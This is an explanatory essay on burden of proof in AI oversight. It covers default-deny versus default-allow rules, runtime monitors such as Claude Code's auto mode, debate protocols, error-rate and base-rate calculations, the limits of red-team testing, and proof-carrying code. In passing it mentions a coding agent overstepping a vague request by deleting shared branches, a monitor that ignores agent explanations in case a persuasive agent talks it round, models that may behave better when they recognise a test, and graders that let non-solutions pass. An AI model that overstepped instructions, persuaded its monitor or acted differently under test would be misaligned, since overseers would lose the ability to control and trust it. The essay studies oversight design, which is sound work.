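# Burden of Proof in AI Oversight: Who Must Justify an AI's Actions

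## What does a burden of proof mean when an AI proposes and an overseer judges?

A burden of proof is a duty to supply enough evidence on a disputed matter. The party that bears it loses if the matter stays unsettled. The idea comes from the courts, but it applies to artificial intelligence (AI) wherever one party proposes something for another to accept or reject. The first party, the proposer, may be an AI offering an answer or proposing an action, a user with a request, or a developer who wants to release a model. The second, the overseer, may be a person, another AI model or an institution.

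Overseers often cannot tell whether a proposal is acceptable, and the outcome then depends on a default. Under default-deny, the overseer blocks a proposal unless someone shows that it is acceptable, so the burden of proof is on the proposer. Default-allow puts the burden on the overseer, who lets a proposal through unless someone shows that it is harmful.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, gives a small example from inside the company. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the branches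 on their own machine.

Suppose nobody can settle whether the agent should delete the branches. The instruction is four words long, the user has gone to lunch, and nothing on the server shows who still needs the branches. Under default-deny, the agent leaves them in place, which causes a delay and some annoyance if the user did want them gone. Under default-allow, it deletes them and may destroy a colleague's unfinished work. The agent and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because of the rule for unsettled cases.

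Anthropic's permission system for the agent would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system's default rules on his blog, where deleting remote branches appears in a list named "soft_deny".

### Four questions inside one phrase

Lawyers have complained for more than a century that "burden of proof" has too many meanings. FindLaw's dictionary entry, *burden of proof*, gives three: the duty to produce evidence, the duty to persuade, and sometimes the strength of evidence that a court requires. AI oversight also raises the question of who decides, which lawyers can usually take for granted in court.

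In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the burden of production, a party's obligation to produce evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The case concerned the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming benefits won in such cases. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, had won black lung benefits under the rule after a judge found the two sides' evidence equally convincing on whether he had the disease and whether it had disabled him. The Court struck down the rule because a federal statute puts the burden of persuasion on the party seeking an order, which here was the claimant.

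The burden of persuasion alone can decide a case, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows. Two parents in Maryland disputed a school district's education plan for their disabled son. An administrative judge heard three days of evidence, thought it close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal trial court then held that the burden belonged to the district. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents and noted that very few cases are true ties.

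That remark holds only when the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be, is low. American civil courts mostly require that a claim be more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and "clear and convincing evidence" falls between the two. A higher standard leaves more cases unsettled by the evidence, so the burden of proof determines more outcomes. *Burdens of Persuasion in Criminal Cases*, a law-review article, recommends telling factfinders not to decide when they cannot be sure enough, and letting a legal rule decide instead.

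Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the user meant the shared branches. If the party with the burden only has to show that its side is more likely than not, the deletion goes ahead whoever has the burden. If the standard is 95%, neither an agent that must prove the deletion acceptable nor an overseer that must prove it harmful can meet it, so the deletion goes ahead only if the overseer has the burden. The burden matters under a 95% standard whenever the chance of harm is between 5% and 95%, but under a 50% standard it matters only in an exact tie.

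Requiring 95% confidence that an action is acceptable is the same as blocking any action with more than a 5% chance of harm. An overseer that can estimate the probability of harm therefore needs only one threshold, which depends on how bad it would be to allow a harmful action or block an acceptable one. The burden of proof matters separately when the overseer can't estimate that probability, for example when all it has to go on is a four-word message from a user who is away.

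In court, a judge or jury decides whether the burden of proof has been met. Coding agents have no settled practice for who decides. Claude Code originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Claude Code's "auto mode" gives the decision to a second AI model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in that mode from August 14, 2026. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement that applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and leaves the remaining cases to a human.

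Asking a human whether to allow or deny an action mostly changes who decides, because someone still has to set a default for when the human does not answer. Auto mode turns to the user after repeated blocks. When it runs without an interface, it has no user to ask, so it ends the process, which is default-deny again.

The burden of production can also pass back and forth during a case while the burden of persuasion stays where it was. American job-discrimination suits often work this way, under a three-step framework that the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). The worker first produces enough evidence to suggest a discriminatory motive, for example that she was qualified for an open job and the employer turned her down in suspicious circumstances. The employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason, but the Supreme Court held in *Texas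 Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that it need not persuade the court that this was its real reason. If the employer produces that evidence, the worker can try to show that the reason was a pretext. She bears the burden of persuasion throughout, so she loses if the court cannot tell whether the employer discriminated.

An overseer of agents could copy this. If it flagged the deletion, the agent would have to produce evidence, such as a list showing that every branch was a year old and already merged into the main code, and the overseer would then have to answer it. Anthropic's monitor, however, never reads the agent's explanations, because a persuasive agent might talk it into a bad decision. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and it treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Unclear cases are therefore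 decided against the agent, even though the evidence in its favor has to come from someone else.

### The two errors

Wherever the burden of proof lies, an overseer can err by blocking a harmless action (a false refusal) or allowing a harmful one (a missed harm).

| | Overseer allows the deletion | Overseer blocks the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: the user meant the shared branches | Correct approval | False refusal |
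| Harmful: the user meant only local branches | Missed harm | Correct block |

Each type of error has its own rate, calculated from one row of the table. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless proposals that the overseer blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful proposals that it lets through. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, and the false-negative rate on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. A quick first filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, had a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a false-negative rate of 6.6%. In auto mode, the model then reasons carefully about whatever the filter flagged. With both stages running, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the false-negative rate rose to 17%. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based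 on only 52 cases, but the second stage clearly reduces false positives while increasing false negatives.

### Completeness and soundness

Theorists who study proofs use the terms completeness and soundness for avoiding these errors. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover (here, the proposer) tries to convince a weaker verifier (the overseer) that a statement is true. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A procedure is complete if, for every true statement, an honest prover can make the verifier accept. It is sound if, for every false statement, no prover can make the verifier accept with more than a small probability.

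*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows the verifier to err by rejecting true claims or accepting false ones. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false claim with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. If the claim is "this deletion is acceptable", the verifier rejects an acceptable deletion with probability at most 1 − *c* when an honest prover argues for it, and approves a harmful one with probability at most *s*, whatever a dishonest prover tries.

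An overseer can be perfectly sound simply by blocking everything, or perfectly complete simply by allowing everything. A default applies one of these two rules only to the cases that the overseer could not settle.

Measured error rates give weaker assurance than these definitions. Soundness has to hold against every strategy a dishonest proposer might use, whereas Anthropic's 17% is an average over agents that were mostly trying to help. Completeness, however, guarantees only that a winning honest argument exists, so an honest proposer that argues badly may still lose.

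For some tasks no overseer can have both properties in full. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title for a gatekeeper that must rule on an AI's program before it runs, even when the safety rule is as simple as never performing one forbidden operation. A gatekeeper that admits only certified programs will therefore refuse some safe ones, however good its rulebook is. More often the obstacle is the amount of work a judgment takes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, which a person would have to read in full to produce a single judgment for training an AI.

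### Base rates

An overseer who knows both error rates still cannot say how likely it is that a blocked action was harmful, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all proposals that are harmful. To illustrate, we can apply auto mode's error rates of 0.4% and 17% to 10,000 actions at three hypothetical base rates.

| Base rate of harm | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that stop real harm |
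|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 40 | 2% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. About two in three blocks stop something harmful at the highest base rate, but only about one in 50 does at the lowest, and the rest are false refusals. A user who saw only the blocks would think the monitor was useful at the highest base rate and broken at the lowest.

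When the evidence about a particular action points neither way, the overseer has only the base rate to go on, and it varies with the type of action. Reading a file destroys nothing, and Claude Code allows it without consulting the monitor. Deleting branches on a shared server is riskier. The base rate can't be inferred from users' past approvals. Users accept 93% of prompts, but some of the actions they accept may be harmful, since people who have stopped reading the prompts will approve those too.

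### Four designs

Debate, safety cases, constitutional classifiers and runtime monitors differ in who proposes, who judges, and what happens when the judge is unsure. In debate, one AI proposes an answer, a second AI argues against it, and a weaker judge decides between them. The result when the judge is unsure depends on the protocol, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an everyday use in which the first AI's output stands unless the second points out a flaw. In a safety case, a developer proposes a stated use for a system and presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for it. A regulator or the company's own leadership judges the argument, and if they remain unsure, the developer has not made its case and should not go ahead. With a constitutional classifier, a user proposes a request or a model proposes a reply, and a separate model trained from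 written rules judges whether it is harmful. The classifier blocks only when its estimate of harm passes a set threshold, so a doubtful request below the threshold goes through. With a runtime monitor, an agent proposes its next action, and a model or a person judges that action before it takes effect. An unsure monitor may block the action, allow it or ask the user. Anthropic's monitor blocks it, tells the agent why so that it can look for a safer route, and brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

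## How sure must an overseer be before it allows an action?

A short calculation turns the costs of the two errors into a threshold for the probability of harm. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the cost of a missed harm and *R* the cost of a false refusal. Allowing the action costs *H* if it is harmful and nothing if it is harmless, so the expected cost of allowing is *pH*. Blocking costs *R* if the action is harmless and nothing if it is harmful, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*)*R*. The overseer should allow the action when

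*pH* < (1 − *p*)*R*.

Adding *pR* to both sides gives *p*(*R* + *H*) < *R*, and therefore

*p* < *R* / (*R* + *H*).

For the coding agent that was going to delete branches from a shared server, suppose a false refusal wastes one minute of the user's time, and a missed harm means a colleague spends 200 minutes rebuilding lost work. Then *R* = 1, *H* = 200, and the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. An overseer that is 99% sure the deletion is harmless should still block it, because allowing it would lose 2 minutes on average and blocking it would lose 0.99.

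Only the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error matters. Judges and textbook writers often justify the high standard of proof in criminal trials by the high stakes. Louis Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, replies in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and that multiplying both harms by the same factor leaves the balance unchanged. He compares the problem to medicine. A risky and expensive cancer treatment makes sense only when the patient almost certainly needs it, whereas a cheap vitamin may be worth taking for a small chance of benefit.

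### Base rates and evidence

Without evidence about a particular action, *p* is the base rate. If 0.1% of such deletions are harmful, allowing one costs 0.2 minutes on average and blocking one costs almost a full minute, so the overseer should allow it. If 1% are harmful, the overseer should block it. The costs are the same in both cases, so the right default depends on the base rate as well as the costs.

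Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to overturn each default. The odds of harm after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the action is harmful and divided by its probability if the action is harmless. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and the threshold of 1/201 means odds of 1 to 200. To justify allowing the deletion, the evidence must therefore be at least 200/99 times (about twice) as likely if the deletion is harmless as if it is harmful.

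Suppose the agent produces a list showing that every branch is a year old and already merged. If such a list is available for 60% of harmless deletions and 20% of harmful ones, it is three times as likely when the deletion is harmless. The probability of harm falls to about 0.3%, and the overseer can allow the deletion. If the list is instead available for 40% of harmful deletions, the probability falls only to about 0.7%, and the overseer should still block the deletion.

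At a base rate of 0.1%, the overseer can block the deletion only with evidence that is about five times as likely if the deletion is harmful as if it is harmless. At a base rate of 10%, the agent would need evidence that is 22 times as likely if the deletion is harmless as if it is harmful. Who must supply evidence, and how much, depends on whether the base rate is above or below the threshold, and by how far.

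### What a run of clean tests can prove

An overseer can also learn about *p* by testing the agent. If the agent's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it completes *n* independent test tasks without a harmful action is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it does complete them all without harm, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *f* at which that chance drops to 5%. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. For example, a hundred operations without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate of 3%.

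With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million clean tests. If the failure rate in tests is also the probability that the next real action is harmful, *n* clean tests are enough to allow actions whose *H* is up to about *n*/3 times *R*. About 600 tests would be enough to allow the branch deletion, and 10,000 would be enough for an action where a missed harm is about 3,300 times as bad as a false refusal.

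The 95% figure means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which would depend on what the overseer believed before the tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding such bounds together exaggerates the risk. If a task has ten steps and each step has passed 10,000 tests without a failure, the ten bounds add up to 0.3%, but all ten true rates are very unlikely to be at their upper limits.

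Telling an unsafe model from one that is only somewhat safer takes more tests than the 3/*n* rule suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By the same reasoning as above, to justify release, a clean run must be 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model does harm on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 0.01% and the safe rate is again half that, it takes 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

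All these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 tests provide roughly as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%.

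Running each prompt only once can also hide failures, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same prompts 100 times on Gemma-3N, a small Google model. The model failed about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to make its answers least random. Estimates of the failure rate were near zero with few repetitions and settled only after a moderate number.

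A bigger problem is that tests differ from real use. An agent might delete no wrong branches in 10,000 tests, because every test server has tidy branch names, and then delete them regularly on a real server with messy names. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the two settings, a run of tests without failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. If no kind of situation is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the bound from 10,000 tests rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, still below the 0.5% threshold for the deletion. If some situations could be up to a hundred times as common, the bound is 3% and the tests no longer justify allowing the deletion.

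Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write. But attackers also look for whatever the tests missed, and a model may recognize a test and behave better during it.

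For rare harms, better tests help more than additional ones. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, in which testers actively try to provoke harmful behavior, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A safe model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand the campaign. If an unsafe model does harm once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence. A failed campaign is evidence of safety only if the campaign succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Measuring the 90% requires trying the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never publish this figure.

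### Asking instead of deciding

An overseer can also put off the decision by asking the user, deferring to an expert or escalating to a manager. Let *A* be the cost of asking, and suppose for now that the answer is always right. Asking is cheaper than allowing when *A* < *pH*, and cheaper than blocking when *A* < (1 − *p*)*R*. It is therefore the best choice when

*A*/*H* < *p* < 1 − *A*/*R*.

If asking the user takes half a minute of their time, the overseer of the branch deletion should ask whenever the probability of harm is between 0.25% and 50%.

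| Probability of harm | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Allow |
| 1% | 2 minutes | 0.99 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Ask |
| 60% | 120 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Block |

Machine learning researchers call this a reject option because the model rejects the case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from abstaining. If the loss is 1 for either kind of error and 0.2 for abstaining, the classifier decides only when it is more than 80% sure, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates.

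Sometimes asking isn't worth it at any *p*. The range above is empty unless *A* is less than *RH*/(*R* + *H*), which for the deletion is just under one minute. When the two errors are equally bad, the limit is half the loss from one error, because at that point the overseer would do as well by guessing. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives the same limit.

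Their survey also describes a weakness of Chow's rule. The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, but in practice a model estimates them from data. An overseer that puts the risk of an action at 0.1% when it is really 1% may allow something it should have asked about. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A model can be very confident but wrong about a novel case, so an overseer needs a separate check for unfamiliar actions. For example, it might ask about any command it has never seen before, however low it estimates the risk of harm to be.

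The user may also answer wrongly. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% and the user approves every harmless deletion, but also approves 30% of the harmful ones. Asking then takes half a minute and adds 0.6 minutes of expected harm, for a total expected loss of 1.1 minutes, which is worse than blocking. This matters for coding agents. Anthropic found that Claude Code users who see many approval prompts stop reading them, and a user who approves everything gives the overseer no information. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive information value if no answer could change what the agent believes, what it may do, or how good its options are.

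*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a procedure for language-model agents. The agent lists what the user might want and assigns a probability to each possibility. For each question it could ask, it simulates the likely answers, estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average, and subtracts the cost of asking. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included agents that asked whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level, a rule that ignores how much is at stake.

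How often an AI should ask also depends heavily on the penalty for asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can either attempt the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a person. If the penalty for a question is 3 units, the robot should ask when its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. At 6 units the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

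How much is lost by asking a person depends on what else that person has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human, who answers at most one question at a time. The paper proves that no ranking of questions that scores each agent separately is optimal, because a question from one agent delays the others. Its own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and reduced losses by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model's agents can keep searching for an answer while they wait, and withdraw the question if they find one. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it loses less time waiting.

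### Deterrence and chilling

The calculations so far assume that the standard of proof doesn't affect which actions are proposed. Kaplow's main argument is that the standard changes what people do, so the best standard depends on those changes as well as on the case at hand.

In Kaplow's basic model, some people can do something harmful and others can do something benign that a court could mistake for it. Each person acts if the private benefit exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose the court starts to accept weaker evidence of guilt, and the expected penalty for the harmful act rises from 100 to 110. This deters people whose benefit lies between those figures. If each harmful act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 for every person deterred, which is the 300 of harm avoided less the benefit of about 105 that the person gives up. People who do the benign act are also more likely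 to be punished by mistake. If their expected penalty rises from 10 to 12, those whose benefit lies between 10 and 12 give up a harmless activity, which Kaplow calls chilling, and society loses about 11 for each of them.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many people are close to each margin. If it deters 20 harmful acts and chills 100 benign ones, society gains 3,900 and loses 1,100. If it chills 500 instead, the loss rises to 5,500 and the court should have kept the stricter standard. None of this depends directly on the probability that a particular defendant is guilty, so the best standard can be far above or far below "more likely than not". Kaplow concedes that the numbers would be hard to obtain.

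Kaplow treats permission for future conduct separately, with examples such as driving licenses, new drugs and company mergers. In the pure case, nobody is punished, and the decision only determines whether the act takes place. The best threshold then depends on base rates, the strength of the evidence, and the harms and benefits, as in the formula above. An examiner should demand more from someone who wants to drive trucks with hazardous cargo than from an ordinary driver. In many cases, however, the decision also affects earlier behavior. A drug company that expects a refusal may not do the research at all, so Kaplow includes these effects too.

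Oversight of AI is mostly mixed in this sense. A strict overseer may deter people from trying to misuse a model, but may also discourage honest users from giving it useful work. The agent is harder to deter, because a blocked action has no consequences for it unless its developers penalize such actions in training.

The base rate of harmful requests also depends on the threshold, because people react to it. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful under a lenient overseer. The overseer applies the formula and starts blocking requests unless it sees evidence that they are harmless. Most people with harmful requests give up, and the base rate falls to 0.1%. At that rate, the formula now implies that the overseer should allow requests by default, but when it does, the same people return. To avoid switching back and forth, the overseer has to compare whole policies, including how people would respond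 to each, and keep to the better one.

### When the harm is unknown or has no limit

The formula needs a value for *H*, and nobody has a good estimate of it for catastrophic harms. If the colleague's lost work would take 2,000 minutes to rebuild instead of 200, the threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the overseer should block the deletion even at a base rate of 0.1%. For a harm such as a pandemic or a permanent loss of human control, estimates of *H* could differ by many factors of ten. If *H* has no upper limit, the threshold falls to zero and the overseer must block every action that has any chance of causing the harm. Asking does not solve this, because *A*/*H*, the probability of harm above which asking is better than allowing, also falls to zero.

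False refusals can be catastrophic too. An overseer that blocks work on a vaccine may let a pandemic continue. *R* is then also very large, so the ratio of the two harms may be moderate. This makes the formula's result less extreme, but the formula is no easier to use because the overseer now has two harms it can't estimate.

Another approach avoids estimating *H* by capping the rate of missed harms and then making as few false refusals as possible. The overseer ranks the evidence by how much more likely it is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless, and blocks actions whose evidence ranks above a cutoff that just meets the cap. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that no other rule that meets the cap makes fewer false refusals. Designers of classifiers with a reject option do something similar when they set a maximum error rate and let the model decide as many cases as it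 can without exceeding that rate.

A tight cap on missed harms can make an overseer refuse many harmless actions. Suppose the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two bell curves of equal width, and a cutoff halfway between them misclassifies 5% of each group. Lowering the cutoff to cap missed harms at 1% raises false refusals to about 17%, and a cap of 0.1% raises them to 42%. The overseer also has to show that it meets the cap. By the 3/*n* rule, a cap of 1% requires about 300 harmful test cases without a miss. Anthropic's test of its monitor used 52 cases of real overstepping, so even if the monitor had caught them all, its miss rate could still have been nearly 6%.

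A cap still implies a value for *H* relative to *R*, and that value depends on how common harmful actions are. In the bell-curve example, if 1% of actions are harmful, a 1% cap gives the same decisions as the original formula with *H* set at about 930 times *R*. If only 0.1% are harmful, the same cap implies a ratio of about 9,400. An overseer that chooses the cap without looking at the base rate therefore doesn't know what ratio it has chosen. A cap on the rate also does not limit the number of harms. With a million harmful attempts, a 1% success rate means 10,000 successes, which is far too many if even one would be a catastrophe.

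Precautionary rules rely even less on numbers. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version of the precautionary principle still allows weighing costs, since it only rules out waiting for certainty. In 1998, a group of scientists and environmental activists went further in the Wingspread Statement, which put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Applied to AI, that would mean denying by default any action or system that might do serious harm.

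The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution itself. Banning a drug puts at risk the patients it would have helped, and banning an AI system that finds security flaws leaves the flaws for attackers to use. Sunstein argues that people who find the principle helpful usually look at one set of risks and overlook the others.

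The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered in 2006 with a narrower principle. He argued that decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. This principle does not apply to the branch deletion, because an overseer can count how often such deletions go wrong and the worst outcome is acceptable for everyone. Releasing a model that might help someone start a pandemic could meet the conditions on probabilities and outcomes. Developers would dispute the condition on gains, because they expect large benefits from the model and care a great deal about losing them.

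## Should the proposer or the overseer bear the burden?

When nobody can estimate how likely or how bad a harm is, the cost threshold can't be applied, and people argue about the burden of proof on other grounds. Those who would put it on the proposer make three claims, each true in some settings and false in others: the proposer has the evidence or can easily get it, a wrong refusal comes to light while a wrong approval may not, and checking evidence takes less work than finding it.

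### Who has the evidence

In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith for valuation. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and handed back the empty setting. The boy sued, but he could not show what the stones were worth because the goldsmith had them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. If a party could easily produce evidence and doesn't, it probably expects the evidence to hurt its case.

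In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that drawing conclusions from silence can push almost everyone to disclose what they know. Suppose AI agents have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer wants the overseer to think well of its agent, and can reveal the score or keep quiet, but can't fake it. If the overseer assumes that a silent developer's agent has an average score of 50, every developer with a higher score gains by revealing it. The remaining agents then average 25, so developers with scores above 25 reveal them too, and this continues until only the developer of the worst agent has nothing to gain. If the overseer assumes the worst about silence, it doesn't have to investigate anyone.

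The result weakens if evidence is costly. If revealing a score costs the equivalent of 10 points, a developer with a score of 20 gains nothing by revealing it, because the silent developers below it average 10. Scores under 20 therefore stay hidden. The result also weakens if some developers have no evidence. Suppose a quarter of them never measured a score, and the overseer can't tell them from those who are hiding one. Developers with scores below 33 can then hide too, because the silent group averages 33. Half of that group never measured a score and would average 50, and the other half averages about 17.

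The coding agent that wants to delete old branches from a shared server can list in a second which ones colleagues have already merged into the main code, so the overseer can reasonably count a missing list against it. But the agent may not have thought of making a list, so its silence is weaker evidence than the goldsmith's. A bare assurance that the deletion is safe is also weak evidence, because the agent could give one whether or not it was true. And only the user knows whether the request was meant to include the shared branches, so the user, not the proposer, can most easily supply evidence on that point.

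### Which mistakes come to light

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advises designers to refuse access by default and grant it only under stated conditions. It calls this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credits it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Four decades later, Levchenko still taught it from the original paper in *CSE 127* (2017), a university course on computer security.

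The reasoning is based on what happens when someone makes a mistake. Suppose a programmer forgets a name when writing the access list for a payroll file. If the list names the people who may open the file, an omitted accountant can't do her job and complains the same morning. If it instead names the people who may not open it, an omitted former employee can still read everyone's salary without anyone noticing.

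Errors also last longer when they are harder to notice. Suppose someone has a 50% chance each week of noticing a wrong refusal but a 2% chance of noticing a wrong permission. The refusal then lasts two weeks on average and the permission lasts 50. Even if both do the same damage per week, the permission does 25 times as much in total. To minimize expected damage, the overseer should then allow access only if the chance of harm is below about 4%.

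*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this kind in published tests of AI agents. In one test set, Terminal-Bench, the program that read the results counted skipped tests as passes, so the researchers had to discard 35 of the 37 tasks. In another, a report with no test results received full marks, so a solution that changed nothing could pass. Developers have little reason to complain about errors that let their agents pass.

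In drug regulation, the errors that go unnoticed are often refusals. If the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that kills people, doctors and families may be able to identify the victims, but if it keeps a good drug off the market, the patients who would have lived never find out. Fail-safe defaults work best when the person refused knows what they have lost and can complain. A user whose agent declines to delete some branches knows this and can complain, but someone who would have benefited from an unreleased model does not and cannot.

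### Checking and finding

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number can take years of computing, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. If evidence of safety were like this, the proposer could do the hard work of producing it and the overseer could check it easily.

The best case for putting the burden on the proposer comes from Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which proposed a way to run programs from strangers. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the user's safety rules, and the user checks the proof with a small, trusted program.

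Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, use the example of an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the computer. The kernel keeps a table that holds a tag and a piece of data for each user's process. A process may read both of its own entries, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel's designer publishes this rule as a logical formula, along with the reasoning steps a proof may use.

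Suppose a supplier writes a program with three instructions:

1. Read the tag.
2. If the tag is zero, stop.
3. Write to the data.

A simple procedure goes through the program backwards and collects everything that must be true for it to be safe. Instruction 3 is safe only if the program may write to the data. Because of instruction 2, this matters only when the tag is not zero. Instruction 1 adds that the program must be allowed to read the tag. The supplier therefore has to prove that the kernel's rule implies the following statement:

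*The program may read the tag and, if the tag is not zero, may write to the data.*

The proof is short because the rule grants both permissions. The supplier attaches it to the program. The kernel works out the statement again from the code it received, checks that each step of the proof is valid, and runs the program. If the supplier had left out instruction 2, the statement would have been that the program may always write to the data. The rule doesn't imply that, so there would be no valid proof and the kernel would not run the program.

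The kernel doesn't need to trust the supplier, only its own rule and the checking software. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the rule. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and was checked only once, and the filters then ran faster than those made safe by other methods. Producing the proofs was the hard part. Necula and Lee automated this for their filters but warned that full automation was impossible in general.

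Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make writing proofs much easier. He reasoned that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) put the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody has to read proofs of that length if a trusted checker verifies them.

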